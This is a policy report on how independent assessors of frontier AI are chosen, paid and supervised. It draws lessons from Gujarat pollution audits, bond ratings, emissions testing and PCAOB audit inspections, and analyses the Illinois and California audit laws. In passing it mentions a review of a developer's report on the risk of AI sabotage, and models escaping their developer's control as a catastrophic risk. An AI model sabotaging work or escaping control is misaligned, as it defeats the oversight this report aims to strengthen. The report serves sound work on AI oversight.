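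A second assessor could fill part of this gap without making the evidence public. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. For the November assessment, a government institute could read the full version, state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, and check whether Anthropic's reason for each redaction holds. The institute would need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence and the right to publish its answer even if Anthropic disliked it.

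## Who chooses and pays the assessor

METR took no fee from Anthropic, but most commercial assessors need paying clients. The company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor who writes a harsh report can lose next year's contract.

A developer can also get a lenient report without anyone being dishonest. Suppose three firms would report 90%, 70% and 40% of the flaws they find, because they disagree about which ones are serious. A developer that picks a firm at random would have about 67% of the flaws reported on average, but one that knows the firms' habits can pick the most lenient and have only 40% reported. Limits on an assessor's shareholdings or on its revenue from one client don't prevent this.

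Careful work also costs more. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a practicing auditor argues that a credible audit market would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

### When reputation should keep assessors honest

The usual reply is that assessors sell credibility. If a firm approves dangerous systems, people will stop trusting its reports, and clients will then have no reason to buy them. On this view, leniency doesn't pay as long as

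chance of discovery × value of the business lost > value of keeping the client

If a client is worth $3 million to the assessor and a scandal would cost the assessor $20 million, the chance of discovery has to be above 15% for the expected loss to exceed the client's value.

This should work when readers learn fairly soon that a report was wrong, and when clients want an assessor those readers trust. A developer that hopes to sell to a cautious bank has a reason to hire a strict firm. But a developer that only needs a report to satisfy a law may prefer a lenient firm, in which case a reputation for leniency brings in work.

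Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that reputation should also matter more where assessors are few. They add that recent American history suggests even a very concentrated market does not keep reports reliable without oversight. Frontier AI has few assessors and some expert readers, which helps. But a flaw may take years to cause visible harm, and redactions can hide the evidence that would reveal a lenient report.

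### The usual system in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The High Court there had introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private audit firm every year. The firm visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

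The rules for auditors looked strict. Each team of four needed relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Many proposals for AI assessors consist of similar rules.

Nobody involved trusted the results. Auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator's staff considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

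### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
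- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty between the two groups.

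| Share of readings | Usual system: auditors | Usual system: repeat measurements | New system: auditors | New system: repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Airborne particles, just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Auditors seem to have invented many of these readings, choosing numbers slightly below the limit to avoid attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. By a rough calculation from the same figures, for every 100 violations that the repeat measurements found, auditors reported about 35 under the usual system and about 86 under the new one. The particle readings show that auditors still invented some results under the new system.

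In the second year of the experiment, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The auditors' qualifications were the same in both groups, so auditor quality does not explain the difference. This may be the experiment's most important result for AI, because better training would not have fixed a problem that came from the auditors' incentives.

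### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

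The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases. Honest reports about AI would probably have a similarly uneven effect, and might have little effect where no regulator, customer or board is prepared to act on them.

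Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they consider these numbers far from definitive.

### Why nobody knows which change did the work

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing every combination would have left about 30 plants in each of 16 groups, too few for meaningful estimates.

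Auditors in the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, so accuracy pay can't explain the whole increase. When accuracy pay began, their reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, and something else could have changed that year.

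The changes probably also depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency attracts business, which weakens the deterrent effect of repeat measurements. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling will still be tempted to skip it. Copying only the cheapest part of the package is therefore unlikely to produce an 80% reduction.

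The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The experiment also needed a willing regulator. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the Gujarat regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team.

### Credit ratings before and after the borrower paid

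A bond rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978, using Moody's as a benchmark.

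While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After issuers started paying instead, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate reduced the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points. That saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

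Because the comparison uses the same bonds, the increase can't be explained by companies in general becoming safer. S&P could still have changed its methods in 1974 for an unrelated reason, but that would probably have affected other bonds too. The increase appeared only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, where S&P could expect a higher fee or the issuer's credit was weaker. The comparison shows that the same agency judged similar bonds differently after the payer changed, but it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid.

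The effect was much smaller than in Gujarat. One possible reason is that investors read ratings and lose money when the ratings are wrong, whereas hardly anyone read the Gujarat audits.

### Garages that compete for drivers

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price but can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to that garage the next year, and the garage may lose repair work worth far more than the test.

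In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this increase means that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

Garages were not spread randomly across neighborhoods, so those in busy areas might differ in other ways. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at cases where competition should have little or no effect. Some facilities, such as those run by a city or a utility, test only their own organization's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

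They also found that competition raised pass rates for cars built before 2001 but had almost no effect on newer ones, for which the rules made a common method of cheating harder. A test that leaves less to the tester's discretion may therefore be safer in a competitive market. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, presumably because they needed customers. More AI assessors would be welcome for many reasons, but if developers choose their own assessors, a larger market could also give them a wider choice of lenient ones.

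### Four ways to arrange this for AI

| Arrangement | Can the developer pick a lenient assessor? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Yes | Assessors compete for the developer's approval |
| Regulator assigns | No | The regulator may lack expertise or come under pressure |
| Levy funds a pool, but developer chooses | Yes | Lenient assessors still get more work |
| Insurer chooses | Only by choosing a lenient insurer | The insurer cares mainly about losses it covers |

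Letting the developer choose and pay the assessor is quick, and a well-meaning developer may know best who has the right expertise. The White House accord allows this. The conflict of interest worsens as a favorable report becomes more valuable, as happened with bond ratings. A California bill that stalled in 2025, SB 813, would have let companies opt into certification in exchange for some protection from liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). If companies could also choose their certifier, they would have a strong reason to look for a lenient one. At a minimum, developers should disclose every assessor they hire or drop, so that others can see whether they are shopping around.

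If a regulator assigns the assessor, a reputation for leniency no longer attracts clients. The fee also has to be outside the developer's control, or the developer could use it to bargain for a milder report. Annual rotation would suit AI developers less well than factories, because an assessor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. CAISI is an obvious candidate to assign assessors, but it relies on voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

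Paying assessors from a pooled fund keeps their pay from depending on any one developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes an independently run fund that would support only assessors with a record of red-teaming and good internal security. According to the plan, funding alone is not enough. The New York garages, for example, charged a fixed price but still competed on leniency because drivers could choose among them. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, which developers could withdraw after a harsh report.

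An insurer has to pay if it underestimates a risk, so its interests are closer to those of the investors who once paid S&P. The Decoder reports that insurers and business customers could push developers towards outside audits even without a law. But insurance policies have limits. If a policy pays at most $500 million, an accident that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $500 million. The insurer would therefore have good reason to check for common, moderate losses, but much less reason to pay for an expensive search for catastrophic ones.

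### The proposed clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines assignment with shared funding. It has four recommendations:

- Congress should create a federal clearinghouse, with direct government oversight of AI auditing firms.
- Auditors should need accreditation against minimum standards.
- Fees from AI companies that opt in should provide stable funding, including for new auditing firms.
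- The clearinghouse should act as a neutral intermediary and assign auditors to audits.

The Federation presents the auditing of company accounts as a precedent for the clearinghouse, because auditors of public companies answer to an independent board. But those companies still hire their own auditors, so the clearinghouse would go considerably further. Like the Gujarat system, it would take the choice of assessor away from the company being assessed and pay the assessor from a common source.

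Suppose six developers join the clearinghouse and each needs one audit a year at a fixed price of $3 million. Together they pay it $18 million a year, plus its running costs. When a developer has a new model, the clearinghouse lists the accredited firms with the right skills, removes those with a conflict of interest, draws one of the rest at random and pays it. The developer gives that firm access to the model but can't replace the firm or withhold its fee.

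The weakest part is the opt-in, because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among them. Under an opt-in scheme, several members could also influence the clearinghouse by threatening to leave together if the audits became too strict. Multi-year commitments would reduce this problem, and compulsory membership would largely remove it. A federal bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would make verification mandatory for the most powerful models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

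The draw could also do little to protect independence when there are so few firms. If eight firms have accreditation but only three can test for biological risks, and one of those has a conflict, the clearinghouse has two to choose from. The developer could guess which two they are and try to win favor with both. Funding new firms would help. It would also add competition, which went with more lenient testing among the New York garages, but that is less worrying when clients can't choose their assessor.

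Assignment might reduce access and skill, because developers may share less with a firm they didn't pick, and the firm they would have picked may know their systems better. In the multiplication from the start of this report, if assignment raised candor from 0.3 to 0.9, the product of access and skill could fall by up to two-thirds before the benefit disappeared. If candor were already 0.8, a fall of 11% would cancel the benefit. The case for a clearinghouse therefore depends heavily on how candid AI assessors are now. Auditors in Gujarat started near the bottom of this range, but there is no comparable figure for AI assessors.

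Political pressure could replace commercial pressure. The Federation wants private auditors to do the testing partly because it worries about growing partisan influence on federal agencies. Oversight of those auditors could suffer too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives reason to suspect that the American body that inspects financial auditors is under pressure to go easy on the largest firms. The clearinghouse could at least protect the assignments by publishing the list of eligible firms before each draw and letting anyone verify that the draw was random.

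The Federation's four recommendations do not include repeat measurements or pay for accuracy, so an assigned auditor could still do careless work for a guaranteed fee. An AI audit is harder to repeat than a water sample because, as in proficiency tests, a different result may only reflect different access or skill. The clearinghouse could start by rerunning selected tests and checking the report against the records.

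An AI audit scheme would probably have to check a larger share of audits than Gujarat did. If each audit has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor with ten independent assignments has only an 11% chance of avoiding a check altogether. At the same rate, an AI auditor with one assignment a year would have a 33% chance of going unchecked for five years. Checking half of all audits would cut that to 3%. If a full repeat cost as much as the original audit, checking half would add about $9 million a year to the $18 million in the example.

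## Who supervises the assessors

Repeating a share of AI audits, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did with pollution measurements, only helps if someone chooses which audits to repeat, judges the results and can act against careless audit firms. Most industries leave supervising assessors to accreditation bodies, which check whether an organization is able to do good work. Auditors of American public companies also answer to a regulator that inspects their completed audits.

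### The chain of accreditation

A laboratory or certifier that wants accreditation applies to a national body, such as UKAS in Britain, for a particular scope, such as measuring lead in drinking water. The body's assessors read the applicant's procedures, check its staff's training and watch them work, for example by joining a certifier's visit to a client. The applicant must correct any serious gaps before the body accredits it. The body then carries out a full reassessment within five years, with visits at least every two years in between. It can suspend the accreditation, narrow its scope or withdraw it.

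Peer review among accreditation bodies is the final level of supervision. Evaluators from other countries' bodies visit each one, and bodies that pass accept one another's accreditations. Applicants pay the accreditor's fees, so accreditors have the same conflict of interest as assessors paid by developers. Each EU country limits this conflict by having a single accreditation body that may not compete for customers. In the United States, several bodies compete, so a laboratory that finds one too strict can try another.

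The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC publish a separate standard for each kind of organization in the chain.

| Standard | Whom it governs | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | UKAS, when it accredits AI certifiers |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Bodies that inspect products, processes or installations | A firm that judges whether one developer's safeguards are adequate |
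| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | A certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify people | An organization that certifies individual AI auditors |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A team that tests models for hacking ability |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes or services | A certifier of AI agents |

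A model tester would normally need to meet ISO/IEC 17025, which requires laboratories to show that their methods suit the purpose and to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. The right standard for a certifier depends on whether it certifies management systems, people or products.

Existing accreditation standards fit auditors of company practices least well. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies if the audit leads to a certificate for a management system, and ISO/IEC 17020 could cover a single inspection. ISO/IEC 17029, a newer standard for organizations that verify claims, may be the closest match for checking what a developer says about its own safety. A firm that did all this work might need three accreditations, and an accreditor could grant each one without checking whether the firm's lead auditor combines the specialists' findings correctly.

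Accreditors also observe only a few assessments, usually on visits arranged in advance. Staff who skip steps at other times can follow the procedure carefully while an accreditor is watching.

### How the American regulator inspects audits

Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Even the largest firms were reviewed only once every three years, and the profession paid for the system. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

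Listed companies, brokers and dealers fund most of the PCAOB's work through a compulsory fee. The fee comes to $306.0 million in 2026, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). An audit firm therefore can't punish a strict inspector by withholding money.

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Aobdia describes these inspections in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*. The PCAOB picks finished audits that seem risky, and partners at large firms say they can't predict which ones. A team of experienced former auditors then spends about a week reading the working papers and questioning the people who did the audit. If the auditors did not gather enough evidence to support their opinion and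 can't give a good explanation, the inspectors record a deficiency.

An audit can be deficient even if the client's accounts were accurate. The same distinction would matter in AI, because an evaluator who skipped half the tests and declared a model safe might be right only by luck.

When an inspection finds a deficiency, the firm has to do the missing work and change how it conducts later audits. The PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of a firm's overall quality control confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, which gives firms a strong reason to fix them but means their clients don't learn of them. The PCAOB can also fine a firm or revoke its registration, which it needs to audit listed companies.

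### The regulator's position in 2026

The PCAOB still has these powers. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it, but the Senate removed that provision. Its independence is more doubtful. The SEC has replaced all but one of its board members, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, and must also approve its budget and rules. *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, by the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), puts the 2026 budget at $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4%.

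The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. He says this could allow more inspections, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). But it would also give the firms some influence over where inspectors look.

In August 2026, the PCAOB published its latest inspection reports on the four largest audit firms. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the probability of such a large overall drop happening by chance is 1 in 14,000, and the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%.

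The firms may have improved that much. But the PCAOB published no explanation, although it had released a staff study of the smaller improvement a year earlier. The firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the law keeps those challenges secret. Inspectors may also have chosen less risky audits, which would lower the rate even if neither the auditors nor the inspectors had changed.

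A published deficiency rate depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors. Suppose 25% of audits are deficient and inspectors report 80% of those, so the published rate is 20%. That rate would fall to 8% if only 10% of audits were deficient, or if the audits stayed just as bad but inspectors reported only 32% of the deficient ones. A supervisor could help readers tell these cases apart by inspecting some audits at random every year and having inspectors regularly re-mark a few old files whose faults are already known.

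### Did inspections improve audits?

More than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) compared them with the small auditors that stayed. Those that left had worse records on peer reviews, PCAOB inspections and compliance with the new rules. The new auditors of their former clients were more likely to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive. DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections improved audit quality by driving out weak auditors.

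*Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, by Fargher, Jiang and Yu, used two other measures and did not find that the departing auditors were worse. The measures were how much clients' profits depended on unusual accounting adjustments and how likely clients were to correct their accounts later.

Aobdia tested such measures against the PCAOB's confidential records of 3,997 inspected audits, 27% of which were deficient. Later corrections and large accounting adjustments were more common where the audit was deficient, but so were going-concern opinions, which researchers often treat as a sign of a good audit. Auditors may do less work once they have issued such an opinion, because the warning protects them from lawsuits. The going-concern result weakens one part of DeFond and Lennox's case, but not their evidence from reviews and inspections. It remains unsettled whether the departing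 auditors were worse. The question matters more in AI, because there are so few assessors that losing even mediocre ones could leave some developers with nobody to hire.

Some foreign governments don't let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, even those whose clients sell shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used these refusals to compare foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed before inspections began, so lasting differences between the countries probably don't explain the results. Aobdia's result casts doubt on going-concern opinions as a measure of audit quality, but not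 on the other two measures.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied investors instead. When a company announces unexpectedly high or low earnings, its share price should move more if investors trust the numbers. They compared 4,289 companies whose American auditors came under inspection with 579 foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. Before inspections, an earnings surprise of 1% moved the American companies' share prices by about 3.7%. They estimate that inspections raised this to about 4.4%.

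Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect at about the same time and could have affected American companies differently from foreign ones. Gipper and colleagues therefore also looked at small auditors, whose first PCAOB inspections were spread over three years. This comparison did not need foreign companies, and investors again reacted more strongly once a company's auditor had been inspected. Two of the three researchers had held roles at the PCAOB, but it did not fund the study.

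*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (Hanlon and Shroff, 2022) surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, and a large majority believed that auditors often change their procedures in response to feedback. Inspectors have an obvious interest in believing that their work has an effect. A worldwide study of oversight boards, which depends less on inspectors' opinions, found that setting up a board improved audit quality, with some evidence that publishing findings and having enforcement powers contributed, according to Amsterdam Business School's *Auditing the auditors*.

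Together, the studies make it likely that outside inspection leads to more careful audits, but they don't measure safety. When an auditor reports more weaknesses, or an AI evaluator reports more flaws, the client still has to fix them. Share prices reflect what investors believe. The equivalent in AI would be customers trusting a developer's safety claims more once someone inspects its auditor, and that extra trust could do harm if the inspectors had missed a dangerous problem. A study of safety would test whether developers with supervised auditors have fewer serious incidents than similar developers whose auditors are unsupervised.

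### An "auditor of auditors" for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar nonprofit for AI. It would set standards for auditors, accredit them and inspect their work. It could fine an auditor for a serious violation, refer the case for enforcement or revoke the accreditation. A government would have final approval of the standards. The organization could still pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

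The proposal has protections that the PCAOB lacks. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, funding would come from varied sources, and much of the board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The SEC's replacement of nearly the whole PCAOB board shows why it is valuable to share the power of appointment and removal among governments. Sharing it would also be hard to arrange, since the governments would have to agree on who may see the secrets of companies they regard as national assets.

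The small number of frontier developers would make some of the supervisor's work easier. If six developers each commission one audit a year, the supervisor could inspect all six audits, so every auditor would expect to be checked. But a single deficient audit would make the deficiency rate 17%, and the next year's rate might be zero. The supervisor should therefore publish the faults it finds in each audit rather than rely on percentages.

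Finding inspectors would be harder. PCAOB inspectors average 12 years of experience in public accounting, and nobody has audited frontier AI for that long. The supervisor would probably have to recruit from the few firms it inspects, and would need strict rules to stop inspectors from reviewing their former employers' audits.

Creating such an organization would take legislation and probably years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reports on auditors, published at least quarterly. These would track how many audits the field can handle and whether audit reports contain enough detail for someone with similar access to reproduce the work. The public reports could embarrass a careless auditor but could not force anyone to hand over working papers.

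### Accreditation without agreed methods

An accreditor needs criteria to check an assessor against. A water laboratory can show that it used a recognized method and found the right amount of lead in a reference sample. The PCAOB was able to adopt the accounting profession's existing auditing standards in 2003 and revise them later. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria exist for frontier AI.

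If accreditation came too early, an accreditor might check only what is easy to check, such as whether an evaluator wrote down a procedure and followed it. An evaluator could then pass by consistently following a poor method. Accreditation could also discourage better methods, because a firm that changed its tests every few months to keep up with new models might have to defend each change to the accreditor.

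This is a good argument against accrediting "frontier AI auditors" in general, but a weaker one against accrediting parts of the work. Penetration testing is an established service, and an accreditor can already check whether a firm keeps adequate records, manages conflicts of interest and confirms which version of a model it tested. Accreditors in other fields sometimes grant a flexible scope, which lets a competent laboratory adjust its methods without seeking approval for each change. An accreditor for model testing could require firms to do well at finding flaws planted in models, instead of prescribing a fixed method.

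Judging a whole company's safety has the fewest agreed methods of any kind of assessment, so accreditation for it should come last. A supervisor could inspect and criticize such audits before accrediting anyone to do them. An inspector does not need to know the ideal way to audit an AI company to see that an auditor ignored contradictory evidence or never asked for the relevant records. Publishing those criticisms would also give standards writers real mistakes to learn from.

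## What American laws require of AI auditors

Illinois and California both passed rules for AI auditors in 2026, although there was no agreed method for auditing a frontier developer. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor but has no system for checking auditors. California regulates auditors but does not generally require private companies to hire one. In both states, the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

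### What an Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden. A single subsection requires annual audits for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

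The auditor checks whether the developer complied with one section of the law. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer must also publish a report on each new model and must not make materially false statements about these risks.

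This audit checks compliance, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Anthropic proposed a broader assessment in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The proposal would require an independent evaluator to state publicly whether it disagrees with the developer's own assessment of the level of risk.

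### Who may audit in Illinois

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, the experience requirement applies to the firm's past hiring, not to the team that does the audit. An accounting firm that once contracted with a safety researcher might meet it, while a leading researcher who works alone might not.

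The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the profession's rules for auditing financial statements. Some of these rules, such as those on planning and evidence, would help an auditor check whether a company followed its own procedures, but they would not help in judging whether a test of a model was any good.

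A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This bars a developer from hiring a young audit firm it has invested in, which a ban on auditors' shareholdings alone would allow. But the law does not define "financial interest". If the term means only ownership, Accenture could audit Anthropic while helping its own clients adopt Claude. A very broad reading might exclude any firm whose pension fund owns a developer's shares through an index fund.

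The ban covers the audit firm, but it is unclear whether it also covers the firm's employees. If an audit team member owns shares in the developer, the audit report must disclose the conflict, but that person may be able to stay on the team. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares.

The developer may pay the auditor as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the audit's results. As with fixed fees elsewhere, the developer can still hire a more lenient firm the next year.

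None of these rules apply to the evaluators who test the models, so those evaluators don't have to be competent or independent. The developer has to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and state in its report on a new model how far outside evaluators were involved. But a well-qualified auditor could correctly report that the developer had used an outside evaluator, as promised, even if that evaluator was bad at eliciting dangerous abilities.

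### Access and the signed report

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the law. The subsection does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models, so an auditor who wants either may have to negotiate for it.

The developer may also make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking, and forbid the auditor to copy or keep anything. These security measures protect valuable secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few working papers. Inspectors of financial audits rely heavily on such papers, so a future supervisor of AI auditors might have little to inspect.

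The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power
- a list of the people involved in the audit
- the firm's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts that team members have
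- the methods and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The list of people and the signature make it harder for a well-known firm to put its name on work by inexperienced staff.

Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer chooses what to redact, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law lets the developer redact what they see. Another section exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. But the law gives officials no clear right to demand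 an unredacted report, and without that right they cannot check whether a redaction only hides something embarrassing.

### What Illinois leaves open

Illinois doesn't require anyone to approve an auditor in advance. The developer first judges whether the auditor is competent, and the attorney general would have to dispute that judgment afterwards. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text with the same audit subsection, lets only the attorney general sue. It caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and $3 million for each later one. If an audit costs $3 million, as in the invented clearinghouse example, skipping the first one would be cheaper than paying for it, though bad publicity would probably deter most large developers from doing this. The penalties apply to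 the developer, so a careless auditor has little to fear from them.

The audit subsection has no rule on consulting. Unless "financial interest" includes consulting contracts, a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then audit them. The subsection also does not restrict people from moving between the audit firm and the developer, so a lead auditor could start work at the developer days after signing a favorable report.

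The laws also don't require developers to change audit firms, so one firm could audit the same developer for 20 years. This omission is easier to defend than the lack of a rule on consulting, because there are so few firms to choose from.

### California's register of auditors

An early version of California's 2025 frontier AI law would have required annual independent audits. Legislators removed the requirement, as they did from several other AI bills, and in September 2026 they regulated the auditors instead.

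The final text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for an AI system to comply with state law. That would include checking whether a developer follows the risk framework the state already requires. It probably would not include testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so many evaluators may never have to register.

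Registering is easy because an auditor needs no certificate, test result or previous experience. It submits a short description of its services, any certificates or accreditations it holds, and a written procedure listing the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement, but clients may well treat a registration number as one, especially since auditors must display it in their advertising.

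The rules for conducting an audit are stricter. The audit team must collectively have the necessary knowledge, skills and abilities, including any specialized expertise. This is a better competence rule than Illinois's because it applies to the people who do the work and lets each member make up for what others lack. But the agency does not check before the audit whether the team meets it.

An auditor must turn down an audit if money, business dealings, a job or any other tie could reasonably be expected to bias its judgment. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count. The test covers business partnerships, free computing credits and close friendships, none of which Illinois law clearly covers. The test is weaker because the auditor is the first to apply it, and two honest firms could disagree about whether a $100,000 consulting contract disqualifies them. The agency can adopt more detailed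 standards.

California also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including any control they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated". Yet the audit report should recommend, where appropriate, how to fix each deficiency, so an auditor that returns the next year may have to judge a fix it recommended. The ban probably allows a brief suggestion but not a detailed design. Leaving the choice of fix to the developer would avoid the problem.

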